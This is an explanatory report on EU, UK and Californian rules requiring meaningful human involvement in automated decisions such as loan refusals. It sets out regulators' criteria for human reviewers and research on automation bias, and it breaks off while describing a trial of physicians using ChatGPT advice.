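# Legal Tests of Human Involvement in Automated Decisions and the Evidence on Automation Bias

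## The rule on decisions taken without human involvement

Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom puts special limits on important decisions about people that an organisation leaves to a computer. These limits apply when a bank's software refuses a loan without anyone reviewing the result. They usually do not apply when an employee looks at the software's result and then refuses the loan, provided the employee's involvement is meaningful. To decide what counts as meaningful, regulators and courts have looked largely at whether the employee may change the result and sees the data behind it. Psychologists studying a different question have found that people with that authority and data can still follow a machine when it is wrong. They call this tendency to give a machine's result too much weight automation bias.

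The rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. The UK kept a copy of the regulation, called the UK GDPR, when it left the EU, and has since rewritten this part of it.

### What Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Automated processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how they will perform at work or whether they will pay. The right applies only if three conditions are all met.

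The rule applies only if there is a decision, a term the EU's Court of Justice interpreted broadly in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA.

Article 22 applies only if the decision rests solely on automated processing, but the GDPR does not define "solely". European regulators count human involvement only if it is meaningful, and reject the literal reading under which an organisation could escape Article 22 by having a clerk press a button. A decision without meaningful human involvement is a solely automated decision, even if someone's name is on the letter. The threshold is the line between solely automated decisions and all others. The machine output is the score, flag, ranking or recommendation that the system produces. The reviewer is the person who sees the machine output and takes or confirms the decision.

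The decision must also have a legal effect or a similarly significant one. Ending a contract or refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect because it changes someone's legal position. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention as examples of decisions with similarly significant effects.

The Court of Justice treats the rule as a prohibition, although its wording suggests a right that someone has to claim. An organisation that takes such a decision without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if nobody complains. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer safeguards that at least allow the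 person to obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must itself contain suitable safeguards. Solely automated decisions may not use data on health, ethnicity, political opinion or the other "special categories" unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits their use for reasons of substantial public interest.

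The organisation must also tell people that it takes solely automated decisions about them and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The same refusal on either side of the threshold

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €8,000. The bank's scoring system gives her 41 points out of 100, and the bank normally lends to applicants who score at least 50.

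If the software sends the refusal by itself, the bank's practice has to fall under one of the exceptions, most likely the one for contracts. The bank has to tell her that it decides automatically and explain the logic. She can demand that an employee look at her case, point out that the late payments on her file date from a stay in hospital, and challenge the refusal.

Now suppose the bank sends the score to an employee, who has the full file open and may lend to people below 50 points. The employee reads for two minutes and refuses. If that counts as meaningful involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. The bank no longer needs an exception. The applicant receives the same letter, based on the same score, but loses her rights under Article 22, including the right to have a person reconsider the decision. The bank still needs a lawful basis for using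 her data, the data must be accurate, and she can ask for a copy. The bank may also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, since that duty covers extensive profiling behind important decisions whether or not a human makes them. Other laws may add protections, as consumer credit law does.

The bank can therefore avoid the strictest rules by having an employee spend a few minutes on each decision. It may do this in good faith, expecting employees to catch errors, and some will. But as long as nobody outside the bank can tell whether the employee weighed the file or just passed on the score, the bank gets the same legal benefit either way.

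Article 22 also relies on a person when software decides alone, because the applicant in the first version can obtain human intervention. But the employee who reopens her case will usually start from the score and the refusal. If people tend to give machine output too much weight, that tendency affects this remedy as well as the threshold test of human involvement.

### From the French act of 1978 to the GDPR

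The rule began in France with the data protection act of 6 January 1978. Article 2 covered decisions that involved an assessment of human conduct. It barred courts from basing such decisions on automatic processing that defined a person's profile or personality, but allowed public authorities and private bodies to do so as long as the processing was not the sole basis. Europe adopted the second, weaker rule. Article 3 of the French act gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automatic processing when someone used its results against them.

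By 1990 the European Commission feared that diverging national laws would hinder the EU's internal market (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019, *The European Union general data protection regulation*), and that year it proposed a directive. The draft closely followed the French "sole basis". The Commission amended its proposal in 1992, this time explaining the article on automated decisions at some length.

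That explanation describes automation bias. The Commission wrote that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it and so abdicate his responsibilities. This concern does not arise where software acts alone, because no person is weighing the result.

In explaining the word "solely", the Commission said it wanted to prohibit the "strict application by the user" of the system's results, which implies that a user is involved. Data processing could help with a decision, but human judgment had to have its place. One example of a prohibited decision was an employer rejecting a job-seeker on the sole basis of a computerised psychological evaluation. A cash machine that refuses to pay out because the customer has passed a credit limit fell outside the rule, because it applies no personality profile.

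The 1992 proposal was in some ways more demanding than anything that came after it. The Commission wanted the share of human judgment to rise with the danger to the person. It rejected the European Parliament's suggestion that a person's consent should be enough, because a job-seeker and an employer are not on equal terms. Its scheme for loans would have decided the example above. A bank could approve a loan on an automatic assessment alone, but after a low score it should protect the applicant, for instance by withholding its answer until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. The GDPR does not scale human involvement to the danger, and explicit consent is one of the exceptions to its rule.

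An explanatory text does not bind a court, and the phrase about the user never became part of the article. The text is still good evidence that the drafters of the European rule did not think a human's presence was enough, and that they thought the reviewer's own judgment was at risk.

The finished rule became Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive of 1995. It obliged member states to give everyone the right not to be subject to decisions with legal or significant effects that were based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of them, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Few companies complied with the Directive, which Hoofnagle and colleagues attribute to its low fines. In 2017, for example, the French authority fined Facebook the maximum it could impose, €150,000. Hoofnagle and colleagues describe the GDPR as extending and refining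 the Directive, with much heavier penalties, and they think it shows a clear policy preference for keeping humans in decision-making.

The book chapter *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* finds that Article 22 on its face protects people better than Article 15 did, though it also raises doubts. The GDPR added an express right to human intervention and the restriction on special categories of data, but kept the word "solely".

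### The UK's new Articles 22A to 22D

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles.

Article 22A puts the regulators' reading of "solely" into statute, so a decision taken without "meaningful human involvement" now counts as solely automated by law. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The text of the EU's Article 22 has no equivalent requirement. The Act does not define "meaningful" or specify how much profiling is too much.

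The larger change is to the rule on solely automated decisions themselves. Previously the UK, like the EU, prohibited them unless an exception applied. Now an organisation may take them as long as it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Solely automated decisions that use special categories of data are still prohibited unless the person explicitly consents, or the decision is needed for a contract or authorised by law and, in either case, there is a substantial public interest. An organisation also may not take solely automated decisions if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using data that the same Act created.

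A British bank in the loan example therefore needs no exception to let its software refuse a loan, provided it uses no special category data. It must still give the applicant the safeguards. Adding a human reviewer would free it only from that duty, so it has less reason than an EU bank to involve a person.

Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations specifying cases in which there is or is not meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A minister could therefore settle the question for a whole category of decisions, when it would otherwise depend on the facts of each one.

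The Act treats the police and the intelligence services separately. For the police, the rules apply only to decisions with adverse effects, and a force may withhold the safeguards (to protect an investigation, for example) if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if nobody has the opportunity to approve, reject or otherwise affect it. The opportunity is enough, even if nobody uses it. If an officer approved every machine output unread, none of those decisions would count as entirely automated. Under the test for everyone else, the same officer would struggle to show meaningful involvement.

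### The Digital Omnibus

In the EU, Article 22 has not changed since 2018, but legislators are working on an amendment that the Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal turns Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also loosen the exception for contracts. European regulators have held that a solely automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work as well. Under the proposal, an organisation could rely on the exception even where a human could take the same decision. EDRi predicted that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

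The member states in the Council of the EU reversed the first of these changes and kept the core of the second. After the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) of 20 February, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, confirms that the compromise preserves "the prohibition with limited exemptions". The looser view of necessity appears in a recital, a passage of the preamble, under which a contract can justify a solely automated decision even if automation is not the only way to take it. *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note for the June meeting, records that the Presidency had nothing to add on either the article or the recital. Both the Commission and the Council kept the phrase "based solely on automated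 processing", so the threshold would not change. They disagree about what an organisation may do once a decision is solely automated.

The member states had expected to settle their position at the end of June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to the Czech industry association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists changes to the GDPR on points including scientific research and the deadline for reporting data breaches, but none to Article 22, so the spring wording probably survived. However, member states did reopen other points over the summer. The Presidency had left a special provision on AI processing out of the articles in June, but it was back by October, as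 The Paypers reported in *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026).

The Council and the Parliament can begin negotiations only once the Parliament has its own position, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* in The Brussels Times. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. They were still discussing the package in November.

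The Omnibus's proposed changes to the right of access may matter as much for Article 22 as its amendment to the article itself. People outside an organisation often learn how it reached a decision by requesting their data. Six Uber drivers did so to find out how the company's systems were making or influencing decisions about them, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data and information about certain automated decisions. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org, describes how Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested the proposed changes against this and other workplace cases for the European Trade Union Institute. They argue that employers would gain broader grounds for refusing such requests, for instance that a worker wants the data for an employment dispute. The institute speaks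 for trade unions, and the Council has also been rewriting the access provisions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a worker who cannot get the records has little chance of showing that the human reviewer only passed on the machine's output.

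## What the law asks of a human reviewer

Neither the GDPR nor the UK's new Article 22A lists what a reviewer must do. Regulators have supplied the detail in guidance. Courts can depart from this guidance, but an organisation designing a review procedure has few other sources to rely on.

The requirements differ in how an outsider could check them. Formal criteria concern the reviewer's position, such as their authority, training or access to data, and an inspector can check them without watching anyone make a decision. Conduct criteria concern what the reviewer does in a particular case, such as weighing the data before deciding. Regulators also write about effect, meaning whether the reviewer's involvement changes the results.

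### The Working Party's guidelines

Most later guidance builds on the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). The Working Party brought together the EU's national data protection authorities until May 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines.

According to the short passage on human involvement, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decisions are still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

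Authority and competence are formal criteria, while the requirement to consider the data concerns the reviewer's conduct. The phrase about actual influence concerns the reviewer's effect on the decision, so the guidelines are not purely formal. If a clerk has written authority to change every profile but simply applies them all, his involvement does not count.

It is less clear how much influence would be enough. The word "routinely" suggests a pattern over many cases, whereas Article 22 concerns a decision about one person. A reviewer who changes one profile in 500 has some influence on the results overall, but that doesn't settle whether a human was involved in the other 499 decisions. A literal reading of the phrase also raises a problem. A reviewer who studied every file and found the profile right each time would produce the same results as a clerk who never looked. The Working Party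 can hardly have meant to treat the two alike, so it probably had the reviewer's conduct in mind as well as the results.

In a second example from the guidelines, a system in effect makes a recommendation. If a human reviews it and "takes account of other factors" in making the final decision, the decision is not solely automated. In the loan example, the late payments are already in the applicant's file, but the hospital stay that explains them is another factor. The guidelines' example shows that considering such factors is enough, but leaves open whether considering only the data the system used can also be enough.

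The Working Party set a slightly higher standard for the person who reopens a case after a solely automated decision. That reviewer also needs the power to change the decision, but should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added.

### The ICO's five criteria

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has expanded these few sentences into a list. It published draft guidance on automated decision-making, or ADM, on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human involved should:

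- assess and review the decision at a suitable point, to ensure "actual impact on the outcome"
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects reviewers to apply it to every decision they make about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If a bank reviews one automated refusal in 20, the other 19 have no meaningful human involvement. This answers part of the question the Working Party left open, because work on one file cannot make up for a lack of work on another.

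The reviewer also has to step in before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while it is still possible to change it. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because that happens long before there is any decision about an individual. Entering the data doesn't count either if the system then makes the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats those decisions as solely automated.

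The requirement that a reviewer be "able to influence" the outcome is a formal criterion, which a reviewer can meet without ever using that ability. Only the "actual impact" in the first item concerns effect, and it is ambiguous. It could mean that the review must change some outcomes, or only that it must come early enough to do so. The ICO's explanation of timing favours the second, weaker reading, because it describes early involvement as the way to let a human exercise real influence.

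The draft's main example of meaningful involvement requires little of the reviewer. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful because the manager made the decision and reviewed the data first. The example does not require the manager to ask why the employee was late.

According to the ICO, Article 22A requires considering how far profiling produced the decision because profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge the outcome. On this view, heavy profiling is a sign that the reviewer may not be able to review the decision properly. The wording of Article 22A could also cover the more direct question of how much of the decision came from the profile, but the draft offers no way to measure that.

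Finally, organisations should keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision. The draft prescribes no format.

The ICO had not published the final version of its ADM guidance by mid-November. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *Technology* list of planned guidance gives "Winter 2026" for publication. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still called the guidance forthcoming. That report, which the law firm Hunton summarised in *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026), takes a position consistent with the draft: some human involvement does not by itself take a decision outside the ADM rules, and oversight means more than looking at results afterwards.

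Regulations in force since May 2026 require the regulator, which became the Information Commission on 30 September, to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026), courts will have to take the code into account, but it will probably not take effect before 2027.

### The reviewer's working conditions

The Spanish and Dutch authorities have paid more attention to whether a reviewer could realistically disagree with the machine. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a blog post by the Spanish authority (AEPD), is organised under four headings: competence, training, independence and diligence, and means.

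The AEPD uses "competence" to mean the power to alter the outcome, which the Working Party called authority. In the AEPD's example, a prisoner applies for parole, a report on the prisoner includes an algorithm's prediction of the risk of reoffending, and a judge decides. A prison officer cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision, so the officer's part in the process does not amount to human involvement. The example does not cover how the judge uses the prediction.

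A reviewer's training has to match the decision. For an automated medical diagnosis, only a health professional in the relevant specialty can dispute the result with knowledge of the facts.

The questions about independence concern pressure on reviewers. An organisation that has invested in a system may discourage its staff from questioning it. It may limit how many decisions they can dispute, or they may suffer for disputing them. The AEPD also warns of a "bias of authority", close to automation bias, which leads reviewers or their supervisors to question automated decisions rarely or never. It proposes reviewing the decision process continuously, sometimes with more than one person supervising, and including assurances that reviewers are diligent, but it does not specify what would count as an assurance.

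The heading on means covers time, information and tools. Some decisions take effect too quickly for anyone to intervene, as when a system stops a passenger from boarding a flight. The AEPD also gives the example of a reviewer who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. That is about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day, which the authority considers generally unfeasible. The reviewer also needs to know about the data on the individual, how the organisation collected it, the system's limits and any context the system left out.

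The same arithmetic applies to the loan example. If the applicant's file is 30 pages long, an employee who refuses the loan after two minutes would have had to read 15 pages a minute to finish it. An inspector can identify this problem from only the length of the files and the number of cases per employee. Time is therefore a formal criterion, although it is more closely tied than authority to how the employee reviews a case.

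The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on its guidance in March 2025 and published the final version on 23 July. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the guidance as practical help for organisations. In the consultation text, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the authority explicitly warns that the document is not a checklist, because the circumstances of each case are decisive.

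In its consultation text, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens starts from what a person can contribute that an algorithm cannot. A system might flag an exceptionally high amount as possible fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. A human would often recognise the reason, or could contact the person and ask. If reviewers have no room to judge which information is relevant, their assessment may not be meaningful, and the decision could still count as solely automated.

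One of the Dutch examples closely resembles the ICO's case of the late employee. An algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. In the ICO's version, it is enough that a manager reviewed the attendance data. The Dutch reviewer finds a fact that explains the data, which is much better evidence that a person assessed the case.

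The Dutch authority doesn't assume that more human judgment is always better, since reviewers have their own biases and a request for more information can burden the person concerned. It also recognises that a score can weaken a reviewer's confidence. In its example, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 based on the cover letter. The interviewer may start to doubt their own judgment, which is harder to explain than a score.

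The final guidance remains this broad, judging by the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2025). Reviewers should consider factors beyond the algorithm's inputs and have genuine authority to override the result. Organisations should keep workloads manageable, design interfaces that prevent automation bias, and monitor the process with measures that include the override rate, which is the share of machine outputs that reviewers depart from. This rate is the only statistic about results that any of these regulators asks for.

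The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) has also applied the idea of meaningful intervention to risk selection, in which a system picks out people for closer checks. In a letter of 8 August 2025, it set the condition that significant consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human intervention, which is the same timing rule as the ICO's.

### California's definition

In September 2025, California's privacy agency completed binding regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act that define human involvement. The rules apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which happens when a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on lending or employment, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

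For a reviewer to count, three things must be true:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

California's requirements are close to the Working Party's, with two differences. First, a Californian reviewer must analyse the machine output as well as the underlying information, so a loan officer who reads the file carefully but does not know what a score of 41 means would not qualify. Second, California has no counterpart to the Working Party's phrase about "actual influence on the result". A reviewer who analyses every output and never changes one is clearly involved under the Californian definition, but may not be on a literal reading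 of the European guidelines.

### Formal criteria, conduct criteria and effect

The table sorts the main requirements, though some could fit in more than one column. Freedom from pressure, for example, is formal when it means that employees have no quota for agreeing with the system, but it is harder to establish whether a particular employee felt pressure.

| Text | Formal criteria | Conduct criteria | Statements about effect |
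|---|---|---|---|
| Article 29 Working Party | Authority and competence to change the decision | Consider all the relevant data | No human involvement without "any actual influence on the result" |
| ICO draft | Ability to influence the outcome; discretion and authority; training; involvement before the decision applies | Review every decision; take relevant data and factors into account | Review should ensure "actual impact on the outcome" |
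| AEPD | Power to alter the outcome; training; freedom from pressure; information, tools and time | Exercise the power diligently; be willing to question the machine | None of its own, but it quotes the Working Party's passage |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Authority; training; manageable workload; access to more than the algorithm's data | Consider all relevant factors, including individual circumstances | Monitoring of override rates |
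| California | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output; authority to make or change the decision | Analyse the output and other relevant information | None |

All of these texts contain at least one conduct criterion, so an organisation that only gave its reviewers authority, training and access to the file would not fully meet any of them. The UK's rule for the intelligence services is purely formal, because an unused opportunity to intervene is enough to satisfy it.

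The formal criteria are the most specific. The ICO lists what reviewers must understand about the system, and the AEPD can calculate a reading speed. The conduct criteria rely on verbs such as "consider", "review" and "take into account", and nobody defines how much consideration is enough. Neither the Working Party nor the ICO gives a figure for the effect criteria.

### What an organisation can show

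The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a bank that claims its loan refusals are not solely automated should expect a regulator to ask for proof.

Most of the proof that the bank meets the formal criteria exists before anyone applies for a loan. The bank can produce a job description, a written rule that lets employees lend below 50 points, training records and the system's access permissions. It can calculate the time available per case from its staffing figures. An inspector can verify all of this, and one set of documents covers every decision the team makes.

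The Working Party asks organisations to record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it takes place, in their impact assessment. But an organisation has to carry out the assessment before it starts the processing, so this document too can describe only the involvement the bank has planned, not what an employee did with a particular file.

Showing how the employee reviewed each case requires a record of that case, and the ICO's draft seems to call for one. The bank could log which documents the employee opened and for how long, and require a written reason for each decision. If each note takes three minutes, 10,000 decisions take 500 hours, which uses up some of the time the scoring system saved. A log proves only that a document was on the screen, and a reason such as "insufficient creditworthiness" may just restate the score. A note that the employee telephoned the applicant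 and confirmed the hospital stay is far more convincing, because the scoring system could not have supplied that fact. But an employee who weighed the file carefully and agreed with the score may have no comparable evidence.

To show that its employees affect outcomes, the bank has to store each machine output separately from the final decision and compare the two over many cases. Suppose 1,000 applicants scored below 50 and employees approved 30 of them, an override rate of 3%. The bank can use this rate to show that employees sometimes influence the result, but not how they handled any one of the 970 refusals. The ICO's draft requires meaningful involvement in each.

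Much of the available information about human checking is weaker than any of this because organisations report it themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures cover AI use in general, including uses that involve no decision about a person, and they don't show what the checking involved.

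The ICO also notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", and infers that solely automated decisions are uncommon because many systems retain some human involvement. Its evidence on recruitment gives reason to doubt that inference. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO often found no meaningful involvement when employers used that label.

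## Automation bias and justified reliance

A bank's records leave unclear whether its staff were right to follow a machine's output. Psychologists can study this in the laboratory, because they know the right answer and can deliberately give participants a wrong output to see who follows it. They have done this since the 1990s, first with flight simulators and more recently with chatbots.

### Errors of commission and omission

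Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, given its reliability and the other information the person has. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term, described people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it themselves.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output even though other available information contradicts it. For example, a loan officer refuses an applicant over a debt that lowers her score, when a statement in the file shows that she repaid it. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the bank's software normally warns of conflicting entries, an employee may overlook a debt listed twice in the file because no warning appeared. Errors of omission are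 harder to find afterwards because there was no output for the employee to disagree with.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, observed both errors in a simulated flight task with 80 student volunteers. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The other half had only the instruments and performed better. Students with the computer missed events that it did not announce. They also followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and the instruments, which were always right. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), their response rates were far lower than those of the students who relied on instruments alone.

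The students had the correct readings in front of them, so a lack of information cannot explain their errors. But they were volunteers with nothing at stake, and professionals might have behaved differently. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments up to that point, found the same errors among experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. Some later results, described below, are more encouraging about expertise.

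### Six explanations for one refusal

The file of the woman with 41 points shows four months of late payments two years ago and regular payments since. An employee reads it for two minutes and refuses the loan. At least six explanations are consistent with the refusal.

The employee may have shown automation bias. Suppose the score is unreliable for people who have recovered from financial trouble, because it counts old late payments as heavily as recent ones. The employee notices the two good years but assumes the score already reflects them, so he gives it too much weight.

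The refusal could equally be justified reliance, which means following a machine's output because there is good reason to think it is right. Suppose instead that the bank has compared past scores with whether borrowers repaid, and found that applicants with around 41 points defaulted far more often than those above 50, even if their recent record was clean. An employee who knows this has good reason to follow the score. Her decision may still be a mistake, since the file doesn't mention the hospital stay behind the late payments, but one bad outcome doesn't make the reliance unjustified. The difference between automation bias and justified reliance here is the score's track record, which is not in the applicant's file.

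Neither explanation shows whether the employee made any assessment of her own. If she followed the output without making one, she deferred to it, whether or not the output was right. An employee who knows that the score predicts better than she does may sensibly defer to it, and the bank may make fewer mistakes as a result. But the regulators' guidance requires her to consider the data, and she has not done so.

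A third possibility is anchoring, the pull of the first number a person sees. It works with numbers from any source, even irrelevant ones, so it isn't specific to machines. The employee reads the file carefully but starts from 41 and adjusts too little. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, describe the usual way to measure this, the weight of advice:

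weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose the employee would have given the applicant 58 points on her own, then sees the score of 41 and settles on 48. The weight is (48 − 58) ÷ (41 − 58), or about 0.59, and she refuses the loan. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, which would put her at about 53, and she would approve the loan. Moving halfway is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, but it would put her at 49.5, and she would refuse. The weight measures how far the score moved her, but someone still has to judge whether it should have moved her that far.

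Selective adherence is the tendency to follow a machine output more readily when it fits what the reviewer already believes about a person or group. The employee thinks that people from the applicant's neighbourhood don't pay their debts, so he accepts a score of 41 as what he expected and looks no further. He would have asked someone from his own neighbourhood about the late payments. Most research on this pattern concerns public officials.

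Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithms, even when they do better than people. It usually leads people to disagree with the algorithm, but not always. An employee who distrusts the scoring system may ignore the score of 41, read about the late payments and refuse on his own judgment. His decision matches the score, but the score did not influence it.

The employee may also think the applicant a good risk and refuse her anyway. If he lends and she defaults, his manager will ask why he went against the score, whereas nobody will question a refusal. He is conforming out of fear of blame, not because he overrates the score, so teaching him about its limitations would change nothing. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) make a related distinction for the military. They attribute errors to the organisation, not to automation bias in the operator, if standard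 procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

### Separating bias from agreement

Even in an experiment, agreement with a wrong output does not prove bias, because people and machines often make the same mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw the AI's wrong diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for physicians who had not seen it. The AI's suggestion can therefore account for only the 16.5-point difference, which was not statistically significant.

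Researchers often measure automation bias by asking people for their own answer first, then showing them the output and counting how often they abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Earlier studies in various medical fields put this rate at 6% to 11%, according to Rosbach and colleagues. Researchers have to leave out changes that the output could not have caused. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images before and after seeing a software recommendation. They replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, but the software had agreed with the correct diagnosis in 33 of those cases, which leaves 13 possible cases of automation bias.

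This method requires people to commit to an answer before they see the output. The bank employee in the example sees the score as soon as she opens the file, so there is no earlier answer to compare with her decision.

### Why people follow wrong outputs

One explanation is that following an output saves effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A bank could unintentionally make following a score easier than overriding it by requiring a written justification for every loan below 50 points and none for a refusal.

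Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. This can happen to someone who has no particular faith in the system. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied errors of omission with alerting systems, argue that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make such errors and so lead to ineffective remedies. Training might help an employee who overrates the software, but it would do less for one who looks at the flagged entries and runs out of time for the rest.

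A third proposed mechanism is that people defer to the machine because they believe it knows better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. But the advisers argued their case in conversation, so the AI may have been more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues isolated the effect of the label more closely by asking people to identify aircraft and then giving them a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants from the general public changed their answer in 12.1% of AI trials and 11.1% of human trials, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among cadets at the US Military Academy, the rates were 6.5% and 6.1%. The AI label alone made little difference to these participants, most of whom were in their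 early twenties.

The last mechanism is a sense of shared responsibility, in which the reviewer takes less care because the decision seems partly the machine's. The evidence is indirect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast images with wrong AI risk estimates. Even when they had put an image in the correct diagnostic category, they changed their patient recommendation to match the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. The researchers interpret this as delegating responsibility. The trainees may instead have treated the estimate as additional information about the patient, which they would have been right to consider had it been accurate.

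All of this depends on how hard the output is to check. FernUniversität in Hagen's *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem* (2023) describes a research project on the legal side of automation bias that identifies three factors: how difficult the output is to verify, whether users are able to verify it, and their working conditions. In this account, strength in one factor does not make up for weakness in another, so a bank gains little from training its employees thoroughly if it gives them only two minutes per file.

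### Experiments with current AI systems

The clearest recent test of professionals is a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

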